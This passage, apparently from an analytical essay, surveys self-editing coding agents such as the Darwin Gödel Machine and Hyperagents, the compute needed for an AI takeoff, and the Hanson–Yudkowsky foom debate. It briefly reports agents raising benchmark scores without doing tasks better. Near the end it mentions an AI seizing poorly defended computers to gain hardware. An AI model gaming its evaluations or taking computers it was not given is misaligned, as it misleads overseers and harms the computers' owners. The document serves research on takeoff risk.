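Part of the measured gain came from choosing the best of many noisy scores. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes many tasks the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2 percent for the first agent to 30.7 percent for the best, a gain of 16.5 points instead of the 24 measured during the search. Like EURISKO's heuristic H59, self-editing agents have also sometimes raised their scores without doing the task any better.

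### Removing self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Roughly three-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't require an agent that had become better at making edits. The rest may have required one, because gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every edit, while the full system kept improving.

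This is nearly a frozen-improver test, but the costs were unequal. Both versions ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, but the full version cost $22,000 and the frozen one about $10,000. Better agents tend to use the language model more, and agents that pass the early tests go on to more expensive ones. With another $12,000, the frozen version might have closed some of the gap, although its early slowdown suggests it would not have closed all of it.

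In the full system, about 41 of 80 new agents (51.3 percent) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5 percent) when the starting agent made every edit. This suggests more directly that the agents had become more reliable at changing themselves.

The archive mattered even more: without it, an agent that had damaged itself still had to make the next edit, and the search achieved almost nothing. Always editing the best agent worked better but fell well short of the full system. SICA, another self-editing agent from 2025, follows a similar rule. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA rose from 17 to 53 percent on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks.

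The archive helped by keeping agents that scored worse than their parents. Two such agents, from rounds 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Because the best agent descended from the one in round 56, the system was still finding better agents in the last third of the run. But Zhang and colleagues described a continuous rise, not an accelerating one, and left open whether it would have continued in a longer run. OpenHands, an agent that people had designed for the same language model, solved 51 percent of the same 200 tasks, about as many as the final agent.

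### Better ways to choose and make edits

DGM assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that DGM and SICA used to choose parents with the best results those parents' descendants later achieved. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so a lower-scoring agent could have better descendants than a higher-scoring one.

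Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), scores an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. If an agent has solved 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants have solved 26 of 40, the clade has solved 30 of 50 and scores 60 percent. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later results after the researchers removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular. They also proved that perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, under simplifying assumptions such as that proofs use no resources.

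In practice, HGM's main benefit was that it used less processor time, 517 hours against 1,231 for DGM. Starting from 40 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM reached 56.7 percent, DGM 53.3 percent and SICA 50 percent. That is 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved, so the differences could easily be due to chance. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, HGM improved an agent from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) gives the agent better evidence before each edit than DGM and HGM, which show it one failed attempt. MGM also lets the agent compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another line (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine*). After 24 edits and 200 tests, MGM raised a Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, while HGM reached 77.9 percent with the same number of each.

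The Polyglot run used an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and took about 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 320 GPU-hours, which is a modest amount of compute. The run's gain is one of the largest by any small self-editing system, but the researchers designed the better editing method, and the search did not change it.

Another system, ELITE, doesn't use task scores during its search. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried several changes on separate copies of itself, read the resulting code and combined the changes that seemed to work together. Automatic checks confirmed only that the new agent ran properly. ELITE's score rose from 60 to 85.6 percent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. DGM reached 86.7 percent but took 8.8 times as long, and HGM reached 88.3 percent but took 3.2 times as long.

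ELITE isn't an evolutionary program search by the usual definition, because it doesn't score its candidates. Its success suggests that much of the progress in these systems comes from the language model's existing knowledge of what a good coding agent looks like. However, performance collapsed without the automatic checks.

Other variants differ in when they make or accept changes. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that AIDE² accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation.

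### Hyperagents

In DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed attempt into a proposed improvement, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

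The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The best hyperagents scored 0.71 on papers and 0.372 on robot rewards. When the original meta agent made every edit, the scores were 0 and 0.213. But the hyperagents only roughly matched a version of DGM whose instructions people had adapted to these tasks. That version scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the differences were not statistically significant.

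The next experiment directly measured how well the meta agents could improve a program. The researchers took hyperagents from the first two tasks and had them build a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve the grader and could not change itself during those rounds.

| Parts carried over from the earlier tasks | Improvement in grading score |
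|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is strong evidence that the search had produced a better improver and that the improvement was not specific to the original tasks. The evolved meta agents recorded which changes had helped and what to try next. But the initial grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from fixing the format.

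The advantage almost disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the hyperagents could keep changing themselves, those with earlier experience scored 0.64 and those starting from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is close to what Perry predicted with Pete and Joe, since a less experienced solver can catch up by improving itself first.

### Whether later rounds improve faster

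None of these systems has shown that later rounds produce larger gains than earlier ones at equal cost. The hyperagent results suggest that gains did not accelerate. The experienced hyperagents reached 0.63 in 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent, and 0.64 in 200 rounds with a meta agent that could keep improving. If the loop had been accelerating, the extra rounds should have added much more.

The test's upper limit may explain part of the slowdown. ProofAutoGrader, which people designed for the same grading task, scored only 0.67. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues improved it to 0.70 with an experienced meta agent. They wrote that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement. MGM's score of 93.2 percent on Polyglot similarly leaves little room for later rounds to show larger gains.

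### Whether the gains carry over

A scaffold that helps only on the tasks used to select it would be of little use to a self-improving system. The researchers tested for this by taking finished agents and changing their language model or their tasks:

| System and original benchmark | What changed | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
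| DGM, SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Tasks: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM, Polyglot | Tasks: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| DGM, Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| HGM, SWE-bench | Tasks: unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| HGM, Polyglot | Tasks: SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| MGM, Polyglot | Tasks: SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
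| MGM, SWE-bench | Model: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The gains usually carried over to other models or benchmarks, sometimes very well. DGM's SWE-bench agent gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used during the search, so its changes, such as better tools for editing files, must be useful in general. But DGM's Polyglot agent gained only about one point with the same Claude model, and HGM's Polyglot agent did worse than its starting agent on SWE-bench Pro. So a high score after self-improvement on one benchmark is weak evidence of general ability.

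### The fixed language model

The agents in all these experiments could rewrite their scaffolds, but not the language model that reads the code, generates ideas and writes the edits. Most of the system that makes the improvements therefore stayed the same. A better scaffold can make better use of the model's abilities, for example by giving it several attempts, but once the scaffold does this well, further changes to it may add little.

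Replacing the model can help as much as a long period of self-editing. DGM's starting agent solved 20 percent of its SWE-bench tasks. HGM began with the same agent but used GPT-5 mini, and solved 40 percent of a set of 60 tasks that overlapped with DGM's. MGM's starting agent, using Qwen3.6, solved 68.3 percent of the same 60 tasks before any edits, more than DGM or HGM had achieved on them after hundreds of tests. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. A newer model also doesn't always help by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19 percent with DGM's starting scaffold, but 59.5 percent with the evolved one.

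A fully self-improving agent would also have to improve its model. Zhang and colleagues suggested that DGM could eventually rewrite its model's training code, but they left this out because training takes so much computation. Some newer projects change both the agent's scaffold and its model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites HELIX, in which a model and its scaffold develop together, and SIA, which updates both the scaffold and the model's weights. The survey by Liu and colleagues that described MetaRSI-v1 also lists Terminal-RSI, which combines rewriting the agent with further training.

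Adding the model to the loop does not guarantee takeoff. MetaRSI-v1 can update its model too, and its loop gain was still below one.

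## How much computation a takeoff would need

Most self-editing agents leave their language model unchanged because training one takes so much computation. If a takeoff needs that much computation, a lone programmer could not start one by accident. But if it needs only a better program, the programmer's own computer might already be powerful enough.

An H100 GPU can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the low precision common in AI training. Epoch gave each of its agents 3,000 GPU-hours, which is near the top of the range for modest compute and comes to about 10²² FLOP at that speed. Real programs run slower, but the estimates below differ by so many powers of ten that this hardly matters.

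### Software as the main limit

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list that natural selection would shape AIs as it had shaped people. Yudkowsky replied that people would probably have enough computing power to build one self-enhancing AI before they had enough to evolve a thousand seed AIs. At the usual pace of hardware progress, the single AI would have a head start of about 15 years. He thought evolution would be useful only inside the AI, on parts small enough to run in large populations.

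This argument assumes that someone knows how to write the single AI and that every member of the population needs its own full share of hardware. DGM's archive held dozens of agents, but they all used the same language model, and each agent used computation only when it was making an edit or being tested.

Hanson also doubted that AI depended on a few big insights. If it did, he wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. The number of missing insights affects how much hardware a takeoff would need, because a single one might take almost no computation to test, while thousands of small ones would each need experiments.

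By 2001, Yudkowsky was considering whether an AI might need the whole internet's computers to become superhuman, but be unable to use them until it was already superhuman. He thought this unlikely because the main constraint was probably "software, not hardware". He expected that a month or two after an AI was good enough to take off using the internet, it would be good enough to do so on the fastest supercomputer, and after another month or two, on the machine its programmers had used to develop it.

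Yudkowsky's timetable requires software to improve extremely fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that better algorithms make AI training about six times as efficient each year. If each of those steps reduces the available computing power by a factor of 1,000, one step would take almost four years at that rate. The post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggested a much higher rate, at which a step would take about 20 months. One critic replied that the higher figure depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Yudkowsky could still be right if progress sped up greatly just before a takeoff, but then his timetable assumes much of what it is supposed to show.

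Byrnes defends a newer version of the software view. He expects researchers to discover a fairly simple learning algorithm that is far more powerful than those behind today's language models, and cites the human cortex as proof that one can exist. He thinks training it would take "frighteningly little" computation. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argued that the computation the brain uses is a good upper bound on what a human-level AI would need.

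A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person reaches adult ability after roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do this computation in 12 days. This is about 100 times the computation in the modest budget, so a takeoff in a basement would need either an algorithm that learns with about a hundredth of the brain's computation or an owner with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend.

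A lifetime's computation may also be too low an estimate, because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth. Ajeya Cotra, who used this "lifetime anchor" in a 2020 report on forecasting AI, gave it very little weight, partly because it didn't fit the size and training needs of existing neural networks. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* disagrees, arguing that an AI that learned as the brain does would be a different kind of program from those networks.

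Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, an evolutionary program search would have to find it. If the search had to train each candidate for a full lifetime, testing a million candidates would take 10³⁰ FLOP. Shorter tests would need less computation, but might eliminate the right algorithm before it had learned enough to stand out.

### What evolution used

Evolution is the one search known to have produced human intelligence, so researchers have used its computation as a rough guide to what an artificial search might need. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, multiplied three quantities:

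- **Neurons.** There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at once. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total is 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom added a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 10²⁵.
- **Time.** They used a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.
- **Computation per neuron.** A very simple simulated neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one. Models that treat groups of neurons together take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

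They concluded that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to repeat all this in a year. The upper end assumes that neurons are simulated in the most detail. The listed figures give a lower end of about 10³⁴, so the published one seems to be a thousand times too low. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 powers of ten, just enough to reach the published lower end.

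Cotra's 2020 report similarly estimated evolution's total computation at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁹ times the modest budget. If evolution is a fair guide, a hobbyist could not repeat its search.

There are good reasons to think the estimate is too high. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution also kept producing the same lethal mutations. A programmer could avoid some of this waste and reward problem-solving directly, with tests that gradually get harder. Lenski and colleagues showed how much suitable rewards can help, though only for a simple logic function. A good test might also require far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they had no good basis for choosing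 between these figures.

Whether a modest search would be enough depends on how far Cotra's estimate of the computation needed can be reduced. It would have to fall by a factor of 10^19. If it fell by only 10^10, the search would still need a billion times more computation than a modest search uses. If it fell by 10^25, a single GPU could finish in about ten seconds.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their environment, and it assumes that Earth is typical. People can only exist on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so its evolution here doesn't show that another search of the same size would succeed. Shulman and Bostrom considered an extreme case in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. They thought the evidence ruled out many specific versions of this idea,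 but not the general possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites human evolution as evidence that further gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder to achieve. The change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called this argument greatly oversimplified.

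The evolution of humans from early hominids used only about one part in three billion of evolution's computation. It took three million years rather than a billion, and before farming, all living humans together had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, compared with 10²⁵ in all animals. A search that began with a design as good as an early hominid's brain might therefore avoid most of the computation. With the simple model of a neuron, however, the remaining part would still take about 10³⁵ FLOP, or 10¹³ times the modest budget.

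### EURISKO in modern units

EURISKO, an early self-modifying program, used little computation. Lenat's work with it on the Traveller fleets took 1,300 processor hours, or 4.7 million seconds. Assuming a Xerox 1100 carried out a million simple operations per second, which is probably an overestimate, the work took about 4.7 × 10¹² operations.

An H100 performs that many operations in about 5 milliseconds. If the assumed speed of EURISKO's computer is ten times too low, the H100 would need about 50 milliseconds. This comparison overstates the GPU's advantage, because EURISKO followed links between Lisp records, while GPUs are best at long runs of identical arithmetic. An ordinary processor core that handled a billion such operations per second would need about 78 minutes. The modest budget of 10²² FLOP would cover roughly two billion projects of this size.

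EURISKO used very little computation, but something else may have kept it from taking off. Lenat found that it slowed down as it exhausted a subject, and that its success rate recovered when people broke its heuristics into shorter pieces. A faster machine would have exhausted the subject sooner, and Lenat's hundred or so reviews of the results would take just as long today.

More speed also helps surprisingly little when possibilities multiply. In the earlier example of a program that combines its concepts in pairs, the second round had 1.6 billion possible combinations, and a third would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸. The H100 is a billion times as fast as the assumed Xerox, which is enough for roughly one more round. Better heuristics could skip most of the combinations, but then the gain would come from the heuristics rather than the extra speed.

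Koza's faster machines brought better results, so extra computation can help a program search. Nobody has reported running EURISKO's recovered code for thousands of times as long without changing anything else. If valuable heuristics kept appearing, Lenat's machine was too slow, but if they stopped at about the same point, its speed was not the main problem.

### Counting the model's training

Searches that use language models look almost as cheap as EURISKO if the cost of training the models is left out. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing record cost about $12, but its models had already learned to program in training that someone else paid for.

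Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, noted in a report on the brain's computing power that developing an AI system takes enough hardware to train it as well as to run it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself in training.

The compute used to run the search should be listed separately from the compute used to train the models. The figures below are rough. Training a model takes about six FLOP per active weight per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. MGM's Polyglot run used an open model with about 3 billion active weights, and the table assumes it was trained on 30 trillion tokens. For ShinkaEvolve, the table assumes that $12 pays for six GPU-hours and that training its models took 10²⁵ FLOP.

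| Search | Computation in the search | Training of its language models | Training as a multiple of the search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MGM on Polyglot, 320 GPU-hours | 10²¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | about 500 |
| ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, $12 | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 500,000 |

Even this leaves out some costs, such as failed training runs and any larger model whose answers helped to train a smaller one.

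What a hobbyist can do today depends mainly on how much computation the search needs, because the models are already trained, millions of people use them, and some are free to download. But a claim that a small amount of computation is enough to produce a self-improving program has to count the computation used to train the model, because most of the program's ability came from that training.

Training computation also has to be counted if the loop needs a better model. Training a replacement for MGM's model from scratch would take about 50 times the modest budget, and the loop would need that much again for each new generation of the model. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation but usually changes the model less.

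### How far algorithms can replace hardware

The best recent evidence for the software view comes from the largest AI companies. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this includes the later training by reinforcement learning. A reply to the post pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

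Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without changing how well a model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures errors in predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

Pretraining progress has sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. We can't tell from the loss figures alone how much of this came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thought more efficient use of computation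 was a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is low for a leading company but still 10,000 times the modest budget. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, and the improvements worked equally well on small computers, training that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit the modest budget in about five years.

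Progress on small computers has been much slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an H100 can do in about three hours. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or slightly less than a doubling each year. At that rate, the same reduction would take almost 15 years.

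A search like autoresearch edits training code but not data, so the relevant gain is the 3.7-fold one from models and methods. That works out to only about 24 percent a year, from the work of the whole field. Patel and Han's tests were fairly easy and the results were noisy, and companies may have better unpublished methods. Even so, a small program would have to improve training code far faster than the field did to take off this way.

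Part of the difference arises because some algorithms help much more in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why this weakens forecasts of takeoff on fixed hardware. In its made-up example, a company triples its training computation in a year, and its new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the previous year's scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient, and this lower figure applies when hardware stops growing. Davidson considers this a small correction for companies that measure progress every few months. The correction would be much larger if someone applied a company's rate of progress to a computer thousands of times smaller.

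A small search on one unchanging machine could skip the work of keeping ever larger groups of chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that companies put a great deal of effort into this. That effort barely shows up in measured efficiency, because it mainly stops efficiency from falling.

But the machine also has to run the experiments. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even while attributing most recent progress to algorithms. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent after separately crediting the extra computation for testing ideas.

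He uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵, where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the computation available for experiments. If C stays fixed, doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times as much labor, and increasing it tenfold takes about 66 times as much.

On a single computer, AI labor and experiments also compete for the same processor. If the program finds a way to get twice as much AI labor from the same processor time, but its experiments take as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46. To get the full doubling, it would also have to halve the processor time each experiment takes. The exponent is a guess fitted to large companies, and a small search could have a different one, but any search that has to test its ideas needs processor time for both AI labor and experiments.

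## Why the loops stalled or continued

More computation would probably have helped some of these systems much more than others. EURISKO slowed down when it ran short of useful things to try, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) was still finding better agents late in its run.

| System | What it varied | What scored the results | Did the improver get better? | Human help | What stopped or limited it |
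|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Concepts, designs and its own heuristics | Simulations, internal scores and Lenat's reviews | Slightly | Frequent reviews and a redesigned language | Few useful changes left in each subject |
| Perry's solver | Its own mix of heuristics | Average result on generated problems | Yes, for two or three rounds | Little during the run | No further gains in the time allowed |
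| Edmonds's evolved operators | Programs and the operators that alter them | Correct answers and average change in fitness | Yes, at one level | Removal of harmful instructions | Limit on program depth |
| Spector's autoconstructive evolution | Programs and how they reproduce | Tests of each problem | Sometimes, but standard methods still did better | Design of the language and tests | Useless offspring, exact copies and slow feedback |
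| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Survival | Copying became almost six times as fast | Design of the language and first program | Probably too little left to gain |
| Avida | Self-copying programs | Rewards for logic tasks | Not measured | Choice of tasks and rewards | Fixed list of tasks |
| Koza's genetic programming | Circuits, lenses and other designs | Mostly simulators | No | Choice of building blocks and tests | No self-improvement loop |
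| AutoML-Zero | Learning algorithms | Accuracy on small tasks | No | Design of the search and its operations | No self-improvement loop |
| Autoresearch | Code that trains a small model | One score after five minutes | No | Instructions and the score | Gains probably shrank |
| AlphaEvolve | Code that people select | Tests that people write | Slightly | Formulation of each problem | Feedback takes months |
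| Self-Taught Optimizer | Its own improvement code | Average score of its solutions | With GPT-4 only | Choice of tasks | Quality of the language model |
| DGM | The agent's own scaffold | Coding benchmarks | Yes | Selection rules and benchmarks | The run ended after 80 rounds |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the procedure for improving it | Benchmarks in several fields | Yes | Selection rules and benchmarks | Little room left on the grading test |

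People supplied the measure of success in nearly every system. Tierra had no such measure, but Ray designed the environment that determined which programs survived. Every loop also left a large part of its improver fixed. EURISKO never managed to improve its control code, Edmonds's ten basic operators stayed the same, and the self-editing agents kept the language model they started with.

When an improver did get better, most of the benefit usually came early. DGM kept going longest, perhaps because of its archive.

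A longer run might have improved DGM further, but it would probably have done little for the hyperagents and nothing for a solver that had really tried every change it could make.

### When gains add up to a takeoff

Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a program 10 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on add up to 20 percent, or about 21 percent when compounded. In general, if the first gain is g and the loop gain (the ratio of each gain to the one before) is a constant q below one, the sum of the gains can never exceed g / (1 − q).

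If the first round improves the program's performance by 10 percent, a loop gain of one keeps the improvement at 10 percent per round, so performance doubles about every seven rounds. With a loop gain of 1.1, performance improves by about 24 percent in the tenth round and about 61 percent in the twentieth.

For improvement that happens continuously, a simple formula is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the program's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the starting speed, and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p − 1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below one, stays constant if p is one, and rises if p is above one. In the table, each program starts with an ability of 1 and a growth rate of 10 percent a week.

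| p | Weeks to go from 1 to 4 | Weeks from 4 to 16 | Weeks from 16 to 64 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

With p at 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after 20 weeks. No real program could do that, so some limit would have to lower k or p first.

A loop gain of one matches a p of one only if each improvement is measured as a percentage of the program's current ability, not in benchmark points.

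Progress can also continue when p is below one. Even at 0.5, ability rises without limit, but more and more slowly. If a program's gains halve every round, its ability approaches a ceiling, which in this formula requires k to fall toward zero. Problems that get gradually harder lower p. Running out of possible changes lowers k, and this may be what stopped Perry's solver.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides p into two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on the next one, since they may provide useful tools but also use up the easy ideas. The second works through AI, because better algorithms make AI more capable and so speed up further discovery. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 percent. The second part is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the direct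 part would have to exceed 0.6 for progress to accelerate.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct part has been well below one. A search that never changes its improver has only the direct part. A frozen-improver test shows whether changing the improver adds anything, but takeoff depends on the sum of both parts.

### Testing as a bottleneck

A search has to make candidates and test them, and better ideas speed up only the first step. Suppose testing takes 90 minutes of a 100-minute cycle and never gets faster. Producing candidates instantly would shorten the cycle to 90 minutes, making the search only 1.11 times as fast. It would make the search ten times as fast only if testing took 10 of the original 100 minutes.

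Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a similar point about programmers. If their other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise their output only up to a limit. For example, if that other work takes half their time, their output can at most double.

Many of the systems in the table spent most of their resources on testing. Koza's simulators often used more computer time than the search, and autoresearch's five-minute tests took up almost all of each cycle.

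A better improver can partly get around this by wasting fewer tests. Autoresearch kept 18 percent of its edits in the run shown on its progress chart, so an improver that made only successful edits would find improvements about 5.5 times as often. Once nearly every edit succeeds, a search can speed up further only by finding larger improvements or using tests that take less compute.

Smaller improvements also take more testing to confirm. Suppose two agents each solve about half of the tasks they attempt, and their results on different tasks are independent. To distinguish a real 10-point difference from chance with reasonable confidence, researchers need to give each agent about 200 tasks. A 5-point difference takes about 800 tasks each, and a 1-point difference about 20,000. Halving the gain quadruples the testing needed to confirm it, so the gain per test falls to an eighth. If a loop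 doesn't increase its testing as gains shrink, it will increasingly select lucky candidates instead of better ones.

Judgment can replace some of this testing, as it did in ELITE's search without task scores. Small, fast tests also help, but they can mislead, as they did in the search that produced Lion. Testing limits a small search most when nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like, as is probably true of a much better improver.

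### Keeping useful changes common

A self-improving program also needs a representation in which useful changes are common and stay common as the program grows. The second requirement is harder to meet. Suppose a change works only if it suits every part of the program that depends on it, and it has an independent 90 percent chance of suiting each one. With five dependent parts, the change works 59 percent of the time. With 50, it works about 0.5 percent of the time. If growth adds connections in this way, improving the program makes further useful changes rarer.

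A programmer can keep the success rate from falling as a program grows by dividing it into parts that each have only a few dependents. If no part has more than five, the rate stays at or above 59 percent. Lenat did roughly this when he broke EURISKO's heuristics into short pieces, but the program rarely did so on its own.

A change must also have an effect that the fitness function can detect, and most changes in Langdon's deep programs had no such effect. A good representation therefore has to limit how far the damage from a change spreads without hiding the change's benefits.

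Language models have made it easier for a program to edit its own code without breaking it, because they were trained on code that people had organized so that others could edit it. This may explain why DGM could keep improving a working scaffold, while EURISKO's attempts to edit its control code only produced bugs.

The language model itself is much harder to edit. Reading or rewriting individual weights is rarely a practical way to improve it, so developers usually change it through training.

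### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom", and their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools that help it make better tools, and keeps the best ones to itself until it can dominate most industries. He agreed that sets of tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, but wrote that these "storms" usually end quickly. In his view, no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

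Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

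Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison. He cared most about how quickly a project's output became an input to its own work, which he called "recursivity". Engelbart's tools helped people work but didn't change their brains. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be improving what it used to make further improvements. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would build on their successes more easily than human teams with tools.

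Yudkowsky also argued that such a loop would either fade quickly or explode. He thought steady progress that people could keep up with was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In the formula, p would have to be almost exactly one.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because when p is near one, growth is much the same for a long time as when p is exactly one. With p at 1.05, a program that has become 1,000 times as capable has a growth rate only about 1.4 times its original rate. The starting speed also matters, since a program that begins by improving 1 percent a year with p at 1.05 is accelerating, but too slowly to be called a takeoff.

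Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware would do little for a stupid algorithm, but could push a good one over the threshold of self-sustaining improvement. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it can sustain a chain reaction. A slowly improving AI might get that hardware by renting it or taking over poorly defended computers. He expected the real explosion to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it.

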